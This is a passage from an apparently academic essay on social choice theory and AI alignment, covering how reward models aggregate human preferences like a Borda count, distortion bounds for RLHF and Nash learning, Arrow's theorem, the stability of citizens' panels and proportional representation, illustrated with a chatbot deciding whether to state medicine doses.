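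Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested Rawls's thought experiment. Across five studies with 2,508 people, some participants chose a principle for an AI system without knowing their own position, while others knew theirs. Those who didn't know their position more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed them on reflection. The difference came from greater attention to fairness, not from politics or attitudes to risk.

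These results suggest that hiding people's positions makes their choices less self-interested, but don't prove that the worst-off should come first. *Justice After Identity* explains that the economist John Harsanyi used a similar device to reach a different conclusion. Someone who has an equal chance of being anyone and wants the best result on average will choose the rule with the highest average welfare, even if the worst-off do badly.

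Reflective endorsement, meaning what people would endorse under better conditions, can count against what a real panel chose, even though it may look like one more procedure. Estlund defines a standard as independent if it does not depend on the actual procedure that produced the decision, and reflective endorsement meets that definition.

Outsiders have an advantage as judges because they didn't enjoy a weekend of attention on the panel and have no decision of their own to defend. Adam Smith described moral judgement as the judgement of an informed and disinterested spectator. But critics of impartiality have long argued that detached judges can miss harms that only the people who suffer them notice. Someone who has never run out of tablets on a Sunday may see nothing wrong with a referral to a pharmacist, so the outside judges should include people with experience like Ana's who were not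 on the panel.

### Who chooses the standard?

These standards can conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a dose. If it answers plainly, 40 of them avoid a dangerous delay in treatment and 3 take an overdose they would not otherwise have taken. Measured welfare probably favours answering, but a floor that forbids contributing to any overdose rules it out. More careful counting would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about what to count. LaCroix makes the same point about tests of AI systems in general, arguing that every metric contains a decision about which errors matter, and to whom.

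If choosing a standard is a value judgement, perhaps the public should make it, but someone must first design a fair way for the public to choose, and someone else may dispute that design. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. Even a rule of one person, one vote assumes that people should have equal power, which some of those affected might reject. Relying on procedure alone therefore doesn't escape the regress, because fairness is itself a value.

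An evaluator can compare the effects of different rules without resolving the disagreement about values. People can accept the factual finding that one rule leads to fewer poisonings than another, even if they would rather judge the rules by something else. They can then argue openly about how much poisonings should count.

The standards often agree. A chatbot that recommends a supplement in place of insulin fails on accuracy, welfare and any sensible minimum standard, and few people would endorse it after learning the effects. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that we can compare available options and remove plain injustices without first describing a perfectly just society. LaCroix is more pessimistic and thinks nobody can measure how far a model falls short of a sufficiently complex objective, because a reliable measure would already have given developers a better training target. That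 may be true of a complete score for alignment, but we can still measure specific harms, just as hospitals can count poisonings without an overall measure of health.

We are also more certain of some values than of others. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people who are uncertain about ethics in general may still be confident that coercion needs a justification. Similarly, most of us are more certain that poisoning a child is bad than of any theory that explains why. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium starts from such judgements. We look for principles that fit them, and when the two clash, we revise whichever seems less secure. A group of like-minded people could make its prejudices consistent in this way, which is a reason to include people who disagree.

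None of this settles the case with 40 delays and 3 overdoses. Reasonable people who know both figures can still disagree about whether a chatbot may contribute to a few overdoses to prevent many more delays. When they do, the choice becomes more like Rawls's bet than his trial, and the case for deciding it by a fair vote is strongest.

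## Which voting rule is hidden in model training, and how good are its choices?

A fair vote still needs a rule for counting the votes. Suppose a developer shows 100 people three replies to a question about a medicine dose. Reply A refers the user to a pharmacist, reply B states the dose plainly, and reply C states it after a page of warnings. Fifty-five people rank A first, B second and C third. The other 45, including Ana, rank B first, C second and A third.

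In a majority vote between A and B, the referral would win by 55 to 45. But if the developer trains a reward model on these people's comparisons in the usual way, the plain dose gets the highest score. This happens even if nobody at the company chooses a voting rule, because fitting a reward model is a way of counting votes.

### How a reward model counts

The formula that turns a reward model's scores into probabilities, σ(score of A − score of B), is called the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each reply a single score, as if all annotators had the same tastes and differed only through random error. This is reasonable when they are judging the same fact, such as whether a stated dose is correct, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. It is less suitable when people disagree because they have different values,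 as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

The model still produces scores when people disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores put the options in the same order as the Borda rule, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. With three options, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place nothing:

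- A gets 55 × 2 + 45 × 0 = 110 points.
- B gets 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145 points.
- C gets 55 × 0 + 45 × 1 = 45 points.

The two methods agree because Borda points are also a count of wins. If all 100 people compare every pair, A wins 55 comparisons against B and 55 against C, for a total of 110. B wins 45 against A and all 100 against C, for a total of 145. Training adjusts the scores until the number of wins the model predicts for each reply equals the number it got. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the reply with the most wins gets the highest score.

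In this example the fitted scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that A wins 37 comparisons against B and 73 against C. The total of 110 is correct, but the model divides it wrongly between the two opponents, predicting that 63 people prefer B to A when only 45 do.

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each reply any score. If the developer asked people to compare A with B five times as often as each of the other pairs, A would get the highest score instead. Leaving out C would have the same effect. Staff who decide which replies to compare can therefore change the winner even if nobody's opinion changes.

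### Rankings leave out how much people care

Whether B deserves to win depends on how good each option is for each person, which the rankings don't show. Economists call a number that measures this a utility. The table gives two sets of invented utilities, from 0 to 1, and both fit the rankings exactly.

| | A: referral | B: plain dose | C: dose after warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority cares more: the 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
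| Minority cares more: the 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minority cares more: average | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.225 |
| Majority cares more: the 55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Majority cares more: the 45 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Majority cares more: average | 0.91 | 0.505 | 0.405 |

If the minority cares more about the choice between A and B, B is much better on average, because people like Ana get nothing from a referral and the majority would be almost as happy with a plain dose. If the majority cares more, perhaps because those 55 people fear overdoses, A is much better, because a referral is only a nuisance to the other 45. In both cases the Borda rule chooses B and a majority vote chooses A, so each rule is right in one case.

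More data of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank options by average utility. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students in the United States. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

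The Borda rule usually ranks options in the same order as average utility if people's utilities vary around each option's average in the same way. It goes wrong when a group has unusually strong feelings about one option, because it gives extreme utilities too little weight. That can also be an advantage, since a rule that fully counted extreme feelings would give fanatics a lot of power.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to make such disagreements visible by training reward models to give each reply a range of scores instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on all of it preferred the harmful reply for 25% of a set of jailbreaks (requests designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving). When they judged each reply by the bottom of its range, one version of the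 new model preferred the harmful reply for only 13%, and it was nearly as good as the ordinary model at recognising helpful replies to harmless questions. But using the bottom of the range is also a value judgement, because it counts against any reply that people disagree about, which could include the one Ana needs.

Average utility is a debatable standard. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, defend weighted sums of utility with a theorem by Harsanyi. He showed that if society's preferences meet certain rationality conditions, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then society must be maximising such a sum. The theorem doesn't provide a way to compare a utility of 1 for Ana with a utility of 1 for somebody else.

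### How much can a method lose?

A method's distortion is the best average utility achievable with full knowledge of people's utilities, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of it. When the majority cares more, choosing B gives a ratio of 0.91 to 0.505, or about 1.8.

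The ratio can be far larger if people always choose the reply they prefer, even when they prefer it only slightly. Suppose 51 people get 0.01 from one reply and nothing from another, while 49 people get nothing from the first and 1 from the second. The majority chooses the first reply, which gives an average of 0.0051, while the second would give 0.49.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, avoid this problem by assuming that each person's choices are somewhat random. They apply the Bradley-Terry formula to individuals, each with their own utilities between 0 and 1:

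P(a person chooses A over B) = σ(β × (that person's utility for A − their utility for B))

β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If someone choosing between their best and worst options picks the worst in 1% of cases, β is about 4.6. The 51 people who hardly care would then choose almost at random, while the 49 would nearly always choose the reply they need, so that reply would win 73% of the comparisons. In the dose example, B would now beat A in 66% of comparisons if the minority cares more, and A would beat B in 67% if the majority does, so the Borda rule would choose the better reply in both cases.

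So randomness in people's choices can reveal how strongly they feel, but only if they hesitate more when less is at stake, which is often doubtful. Someone may choose a correctly spelled reply over a misspelled one every time without caring much, yet hesitate for a long time over whether a chatbot should tell a frightened parent to wait until morning.

Even if the assumption holds, some loss is unavoidable. A small group might get a lot from one reply and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets a tiny benefit from every reply except that one. If the group is the right size, every comparison splits 50–50, so the data don't show which reply the group needs. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), where e is about 2.718. When β is 4.6, this limit is about 2.34, so no method can guarantee more than roughly 43% of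 the best possible average.

Nash learning from human feedback, a newer alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit. It looks for a reply, or a random mix of replies, that no alternative would beat in more than half of the comparisons, and it does this without using scores. In the original example, where 55 people always choose A over B, it would choose the referral.

RLHF does worse, especially because developers limit how far training can move a chatbot from its earlier behaviour. Suppose nearly everyone mildly likes reply A, a tiny minority loves reply B, and annotators mostly compare these two with a popular reply C that the chatbot can hardly ever produce. A almost always loses to C, while B wins the few comparisons judged by people who love it, so the reward model can score B above A. The chatbot can't use C, so it produces B, which few people want.

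The table shows the distortion each method can guarantee when β is 4.6 and comparisons are unlimited. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| | Training can change the chatbot freely | Training must stay close to earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34 and at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β, and has no limit for some ways of pairing replies |
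| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | 2.34 | 2.34 |

These figures describe worst cases. Gölz and colleagues analyse one question at a time, so they leave out how a chatbot generalises from one question to another. They also don't know how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare replies that the chatbot tends to produce. Their most alarming result relies on a big mismatch between the replies annotators compare and the ones the chatbot tends to produce.

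Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used real people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison for each person and measured the distortion within groups. In the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with a method that could give different groups different coffees. A chatbot that knew about Ana's condition could likewise give her the dose and refer other people to a pharmacist.

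### Tests for a voting rule

Social choice theorists study ways of combining preferences. They often judge a rule by axioms, which are formal requirements they think a good rule should meet. Pareto efficiency requires that if everybody ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too, so B must come above C in the dose example. The Condorcet criterion requires an option to win if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. A would beat both B and C by 55 to 45, so the Borda rule violates this criterion by choosing B.

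Violating the Condorcet criterion is not clearly a fault. If the minority cares more than the majority, B is the better choice, but the criterion requires choosing the other option.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three options, no voting rule can pass all of a short list of reasonable tests. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, and it must be Pareto efficient. It must also rank any two options using only how people rank those two, and it must not always copy the same person's ranking.

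The dose example shows how the Borda rule fails. It ranks B above A when all three replies are on the list, but A above B when C is removed, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Deciding every pair by majority vote avoids this problem, but the results can form a cycle. Suppose a third of the voters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no ranking can match all three results. Copying one person's ranking avoids both problems, but few people would call it fair.

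Some rules can still be better than others under Arrow's theorem, but a developer has to decide which failure matters least. Developers who adopt the standard training method have usually made that decision without noticing. An and Du add that classical results of this kind cover every possible set of votes, so they can rule out methods that would work well on realistic data. The theorem also applies only to rankings. A rule could avoid it by using reliable information about how strongly people feel, but someone would then have to compare one person's feelings with another's.

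### When training overrules everybody

The Borda rule is at least Pareto efficient, but Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can fail to be. A real reward model can't learn each reply's score separately, because it has to score replies that no annotator has seen. They study the simplest kind that can score unseen replies, a linear model, which describes each reply by a list of features and gives each feature a fixed weight. For example, each warning might add two points and each extra sentence might subtract one. They assume that each person's ranking also comes from such weights.

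The proof uses six replies with two features each. Two groups of voters disagree about every pair of replies except one, and the two replies in that pair are almost identical. Training produces the weights that best fit the large disputes. In the pair the voters agree on, those weights make the model rank the reply that every voter considers worse above the other.

The result holds for the Bradley-Terry model and a wide range of similar training methods, even if everyone submits a complete ranking and every pair counts equally. These methods also fail pairwise majority consistency, which extends the Condorcet criterion to whole rankings. It requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

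Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that passes both tests. It counts how many other replies each reply would beat in a majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the replies that some set of weights could put there and chooses the one with the most victories, never reversing a unanimous preference. They present the rule as a way of thinking about training methods and did not set out to outperform RLHF in practice.

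Replacing the linear model with a more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that Pareto efficiency can still fail, even with only three voters. This is true when the scores come from a polynomial of any fixed degree, or from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. They suspect that the same is true of deeper networks, but have not proved it.

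They also apply the result to written principles by treating each principle as a voter. If "be helpful" and "avoid toxic language" both favour one reply, a reward model could still score the other higher. That ranking would be hard to defend to the people who wrote the principles, because the principles agreed.

Hollender and Kraiczy propose fixing this by changing the data. A model with few weights can't fit every comparison, so common comparisons, and those between very different replies, affect it most. If the comparisons cover every possible trade-off between features evenly and all count equally, a linear model trained in the usual way becomes Pareto efficient. It can still violate pairwise majority consistency, but they doubt that this property is always desirable. With two groups of voters, it would require the model to adopt the first group's views entirely if that group made up 51%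 of voters, and the second group's entirely if the first made up 49%, when a compromise might be better.

These proofs rely on cases constructed to make training fail, so they show that a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference, but not how often commercial ones do. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method for training linear reward models that breaks the two requirements less often than Bradley-Terry training. The method can use real preference data, including incomplete rankings and majority preferences that form a cycle.

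### What the tests leave out

An axiom can apply to a rule or to a single result. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) contrasts requiring a rule to be Pareto efficient with requiring an outcome to be Pareto optimal. If a manager tosses a coin between B and C and it lands on B, the result passes as long as there is no option that everyone prefers to B. The manager's method still fails if everyone prefers another option to C, because the coin could have landed on C. An evaluator can check a result using only the votes and the decision, but checking a rule also means considering votes that people might have cast but didn't.

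Both checks take the voters and the list of replies as given. Suppose the developer had recruited its 100 people from an epilepsy charity, and 80 of them had ranked B first. The Borda rule and a majority vote would both have chosen B, and each would pass and fail the same axioms as before. All 100 people might also have preferred a reply that stated the dose, described the signs of an overdose and gave a telephone number for urgent advice. If that reply wasn't on the list, choosing B doesn't break Pareto efficiency.

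*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) therefore treats axioms as a way to find faults in the stage of training that combines people's feedback. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should also use social choice theory to decide whom to ask and what kind of feedback to collect. For example, developers could draw the panel by lot or let participants write their own replies before addressing the Borda rule.

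A rule can also satisfy the axioms and still repeat a mistake that everybody makes. If all 100 people prefer a confident reply with the wrong dose to a hesitant reply with the right one, a Pareto-efficient rule has to rank the confident reply higher.

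## Would the same exercise give the same answer twice?

A voting rule always turns the same rankings into the same result, but an organiser who repeated the whole exercise would not collect the same rankings. Different people might accept the invitation, and a new facilitator might steer the discussion differently. The organiser might reword a question or use another AI model to summarise the answers. Some people would also answer the same question differently on another day. A larger panel reduces the effect of chance on who takes part, but it does not correct for a loaded question.

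### How often does a sample get the majority wrong?

Suppose 52% of a population would let a chatbot state medicine doses and 48% would not. If a developer draws 1,000 people at random, the panel will include 480 opponents on average. That number varies from panel to panel, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 15.8 people. Opponents need at least 501 people for a majority. The number of opponents closely follows a bell curve, so the chance of a majority is roughly the share of the curve above 500.5, which is 1.3 standard deviations above the average. About one panel in ten would therefore report a majority against stating doses.

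With 100 people, the expected number of opponents is 48 and the standard deviation is 5. The cutoff for a majority, 50.5, is only half a standard deviation above 48, so opponents would be the majority in about 31% of such panels. A panel ten times as large has ten times the expected lead but only about three times the variation, so chance is less likely to reverse its result.

| People on the panel | Majority for stating doses | Tie | Majority against | Two panels reach opposite majorities |
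|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 48% | 18% | 34% | 33% |
| 100 | 62% | 7% | 31% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 1% | 10% | 17% |

The last column is twice the product of the two majority columns, calculated before rounding. It is lower for 18 people than for 100 only because small panels often tie. The risk also falls quickly as opinion becomes less evenly divided. If 60% of the population favoured stating doses, a panel of 100 would get the majority wrong less than 2% of the time.

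These figures assume that everyone the developer draws takes part. If people who worry about overdoses are more likely to reply, most of those who accept may be opponents even though most of the population is not. In that case, a larger panel makes the wrong answer more likely.

### Many questions at once

A chatbot needs rules for far more questions than a panel can discuss. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) asks how many opinions a developer must collect in that case. In Qiu's model, each data point is one randomly chosen person's answer to one randomly chosen question. The developer has a list of possible policies, each of which answers every question, and picks the one that matches the most answers in the sample.

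For yes-or-no questions, Qiu proved that every policy's score in the sample is probably close to its score in the whole population if the number of answers is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two scores, δ is the acceptable chance of a larger gap, and c is a constant. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the list of policies is. It is the largest number of questions for which the list contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Halving the acceptable gap requires a little more than four times as many answers.

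Flexibility matters because a flexible list can fit a panel's quirks. Three panellists who distrust a particular painkiller would hardly affect a single rule for all medicines, but they might decide the rule for that painkiller if the developer writes a separate one for each medicine. Because the theorem does not specify c, a developer can use it to work out how the required sample grows, but not how many people to recruit.

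Qiu's guarantee covers how well a policy matches people's opinions, not whether two panels would choose the same policy. In the 52–48 population, one rule on doses matches 52% of people and the opposite rule matches 48%. Two panels could therefore choose opposite rules and both score close to the best available. For questions with three or more possible answers, Qiu also proves results similar to Arrow's theorem, so collecting more data does not remove the conflicts between reasonable requirements.

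### Different raters, different rankings

When people judge chatbots, the results often seem to be close. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked with language models and rated the replies, and the researchers used the ratings to rank 21 models. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the ranking varied so much by chance that the top ten models came out fairly even.

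Where participants lived also affected the ranking. The model llama-7b ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than it did overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since each region had fewer raters than the whole dataset. These models are long out of date, but the size of the shifts is still of interest.

The researchers then tested what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 or 20 people were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the American data, groups made up only of men tended to make worse choices for the population than groups drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to make slightly better choices for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who were not white. A developer could repeat the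 exercise with white participants many times, get a consistent result and never notice that it was worse for everyone else.

No choice would have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a given participant's favourite of the four they saw.

### The same people on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and reordered the facts about them to make the repeats harder to recognise.

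The larger of two studies had 52 participants who answered enough questions to be analyzed. On three easy pairs of patients, they made their own usual choice more than 99% of the time, compared with 86% to 88% on three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 chose the same patient every time in all six pairs. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues report that participants changed their answers to contested dilemmas around 10–18% of the time on average.

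Many participants who changed their answers were probably torn rather than careless. People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 for one contested pair. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to facts such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Answers varied most when the two patients were nearly equal by that person's weights. Some answers may have changed because the facts appeared in a different order, an effect the study did not separate from a change of mind.

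Developers often use a person's answers to predict what they would say about new cases, and any instability in the answers carries over into the predictions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions gave the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Part of the 20% disagreement comes from the modelling, because agreement reached only 89% for an artificial participant who followed fixed rules perfectly.

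When many people answer, some of the changes cancel out. Suppose everyone in the 52–48 population independently gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. On any given day, 51.4% (0.52 × 0.86 + 0.48 × 0.14) would favour stating doses. The chance that a panel of 1,000 reports a majority against stating them rises from 10% to 17%. This modest increase depends on people changing their answers independently, but a news story about a poisoned child could push many of them the same way. Boerstler and colleagues measured individuals rather than group results.

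### Wording and software

The wording of a question can change people's answers. In 1940 the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54% said it should. He asked others whether it should allow such speeches, and 75% said it should not. A model spec consists largely of things a model may and may not do, so an organiser has to choose repeatedly between "forbid" and "allow".

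The result also depends on which topics participants are asked to discuss. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* gave participants three kinds of instruction, which were to talk about anything, about their values, or about something controversial. The model zephyr-7b ranked high in the controversial conversations and much lower in the unguided ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. An organiser could have favoured either model by choosing which instruction to give.

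AI models that interpret people's answers are another source of variation. OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker, for example, might have found different disagreements if OpenAI had built it on a different model.

This is probably the easiest kind of instability to test, because nobody has to recruit another panel. The organiser can give the same transcripts to several AI models, several times each, and compare the rules they draft. The organiser should also try transcripts in which participants say something quite different. If the models still draft "be careful and respect the user", then agreement between two real panels might come from the models rather than from what the participants said.

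### Who leads the discussion?

In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2011) studied public meetings across São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off Central Africa that expected to earn money from oil. The organisers assigned discussion leaders to the meetings at random. If leaders had chosen their own groups, they might have ended up with people who already agreed with them, making it impossible to tell who influenced whom.

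For many of the questions, differences between facilitators accounted for more than a third of the variation in results. A government that took the record of one meeting to show what local people thought would partly have been reading the views or habits of its own facilitator.

By contrast, a nationwide experiment in Tanzania found no evidence that facilitators or fellow group members had distorted the effects of discussion. After the country discovered large reserves of natural gas, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a representative sample of voters to hear from experts and discuss policy in small groups. Discussion increased support for independent oversight of the gas money, limits on government borrowing, and selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home.

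The two experiments are compatible, because leaders can matter in one format and hardly at all in another. James Fishkin, who worked on the Tanzanian study, developed the Deliberative Poll, in which moderators learn to intervene as little as possible and participants fill in their own questionnaires. Private questionnaires give a moderator less power than a group verdict does. An AI developer can't assume that its own facilitators are harmless, but it can test them by copying the random assignment.

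### Two juries, one question

The most direct test of stability is to run the exercise twice. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues did this with two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. Both used the same materials and expert presentations and had the same two facilitators.

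The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made them less accurate. They chose between three systems. One gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, one gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, and one gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert. The jurors voted separately on using such systems to diagnose strokes, match donated kidneys to patients, screen job applicants and make decisions in criminal justice.

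The two juries voted similarly on everything except job applicants. On strokes and kidneys, about nine in ten jurors across both juries chose the most accurate system. The votes on job applicants were as follows.

| | Full explanation | Partial explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coventry | 1 | 14 | 3 |

If all 36 people had voted independently and been divided between the cities at random, a split this uneven would occur about once in 50 times. With four topics, the chance of at least one such split would be nearly 8%. But the jurors' votes were not independent, because they had spent days talking to one another, and a persuasive person in Coventry might have moved several votes. A developer who had run only the Coventry jury would have reported strong public support for partial explanations.

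Agreement between the juries is also less reassuring than it looks. Using the same facilitators and witnesses made the comparison fair, but it means any influence they had would have affected both juries. Nearly nine in ten jurors had also answered an advertisement on the same job website. An organiser has to change the facilitators or the witnesses to find out whether the result depends on them.

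Location can matter as well. Three citizens' juries in Scotland followed the same plan to discuss principles for developing wind farms. The jury in Helensburgh, near a proposed wind farm, began with the most negative views and became more negative. The jury in Aberfeldy, near an existing wind farm, remained favourable to wind power in general. With only 47 jurors in all, the effect of place is hard to separate from the effect of a few forceful people.

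### How a shared scale prevents cycles

Even when nobody changes their mind, the result can depend on the order of the votes. This happens when majorities form a cycle, so that each of three options loses to one of the others. If people vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) investigated whether discussion makes cycles less likely. Their argument relies on single-peaked preferences. A group has these if the options can be arranged along a single line so that every member has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

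For example, a chatbot could state a dose at once, state it after asking the user's age and weight, or refer every user to a pharmacist. These options run from permissive to strict. If someone most prefers stating the dose at once, her ranking fits this order if she puts referral last, but not if she puts asking questions last, perhaps because she dislikes giving personal details to a chatbot.

Suppose 101 people all fit this line. Forty want the dose at once, 25 want the questions and 36 want the referral. In a vote between the questions and the immediate dose, the 36 people who want the referral join the 25 who want the questions, and the questions win 61 to 40. The questions also beat the referral 65 to 36. The middle option beats both others even though the fewest people rank it first.

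The same reasoning works for longer lines. If an odd number of voters stand in the order of their favourites, the person in the middle is the median voter. In a vote between her favourite and any option to its right, she and everyone whose favourite is the same or further left will choose her favourite, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to options on the left, so her favourite beats every other option. If we then remove it, preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so one of those options beats all the others. Repeating this step produces a complete ranking with no cycle.

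Real groups rarely fit a line perfectly, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit any single line, before and after nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues. That share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on seven issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas, and by 12 points on three that had received moderate attention. It hardly changed on three prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy.

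Agreement about first choices fell slightly by List and colleagues' index, but discussion seems to have helped people see what they disagreed about, such as a choice between cheap, dirty coal and cleaner but more expensive wind power. The increase was 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 points among those who knew less, which suggests that learning contributed. However, the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, and nine of the 13 issues concerned electricity in Texas.

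Few people have argued at length about detailed rules for chatbots, so these rules may resemble Texan electricity policy more than the monarchy. If so, discussion could make the order of votes less likely to decide the result. But people can get a shared scale from the briefing materials or from politicians they follow. Organisers who present every question about medicine as a trade-off between safety and convenience might produce single-peaked preferences and leave no room for Ana's point that stating the dose can be the safe option on a Sunday night.

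### Is a stable scheme a better one?

A developer that claims to have found out what the public wants needs a fairly stable result. If another facilitator would have produced the opposite rule, people who dislike the rule can reasonably ask why they should treat it as the public's view. The objection is stronger if the developer chose the facilitator.

A scheme can give the same result every time and still be worthless. If a developer convened a new panel every month but always published a rule it had written beforehand, the result would never vary, because the panels would have no influence. A repeat test therefore needs to check that the result stays the same when only the facilitator changes, and that it changes when people's views do.

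Developers could also raise their stability scores by asking easy questions. Participants in the kidney study almost never changed their answers to the uncontroversial pairs, and the two juries agreed about strokes. The choice of method may not matter much on such questions either. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of combining people's preferences into a rule for ranking options. On three real datasets, where people's views were fairly similar, all five methods produced results that each group of voters agreed with at least in proportion to its size. On subsets of the data selected for more disagreement, the methods performed very differently. A stability score therefore means little unless the developer also reports how divided people were.

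When the public is closely divided, getting a different answer the second time makes little difference to how many people get the rule they want. If 52% of people want one rule and 48% want the other, either choice satisfies about half the public, and the accurate finding is that opinion is nearly even. The choice can still have serious effects on patients, which is a reason to gather more evidence about poisonings and missed treatment before paying for a third panel.

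Changes of mind are harder to judge, because people who learn something relevant have a good reason to change their answers. On eight of the 13 issues in the Deliberative Polls, the option that would beat every other in a majority vote was different after discussion. Where researchers measured factual knowledge, participants' scores also rose, by an average of 22 percentage points. A measure that only compared answers from before and after discussion would count the different result as a failure.

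Panel members who change their minds during discussion may have been persuaded by the evidence, or they may have followed a confident speaker. Comparing one panel before and after discussion cannot show which happened, but comparing several panels after discussion can help. Suppose four panels hear the same balanced evidence from different witnesses, under different facilitators, and all of them move towards letting the chatbot state doses. The evidence is then a likely cause. If two panels move one way and two the other, the developer should find out what happened in the discussions before it writes the rule.

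## What happens to people who are outvoted?

Suppose a developer asks 100 people which of 20 candidate principles belong in a ten-principle constitution. Seventy people approve one set of ten, and the other 30 approve the remaining ten. If the developer counts approvals, each of the majority's principles gets 70 and each of the minority's gets 30, so the majority's principles fill all ten places. A second panel would almost certainly produce the same result.

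A proportional rule would give the majority seven places and the minority three. Researchers have proposed ways to bring a chatbot's training closer to proportionality. Other methods give outvoted people something else instead of a share, such as priority or a veto.

### How many places does a minority deserve?

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a minimum standard, called justified representation, for votes with several winners. With 100 voters and ten places, there is one place for every ten people. So if ten or more people all approve the same principle, at least one of them should approve something in the final constitution. The majority's ten principles fail this standard because the 30 people in the minority agree with one another and none of them approves anything on the list.

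Giving the minority one place would meet the standard, even though its 30 members are three times the number needed to qualify for one. A stronger version, extended justified representation, takes account of a group's size. Thirty people who agree on three principles must include someone who approves at least three of the winners, and 70 people who agree on seven must include someone who approves at least seven. In this example, only seven places for the majority and three for the minority would satisfy both requirements.

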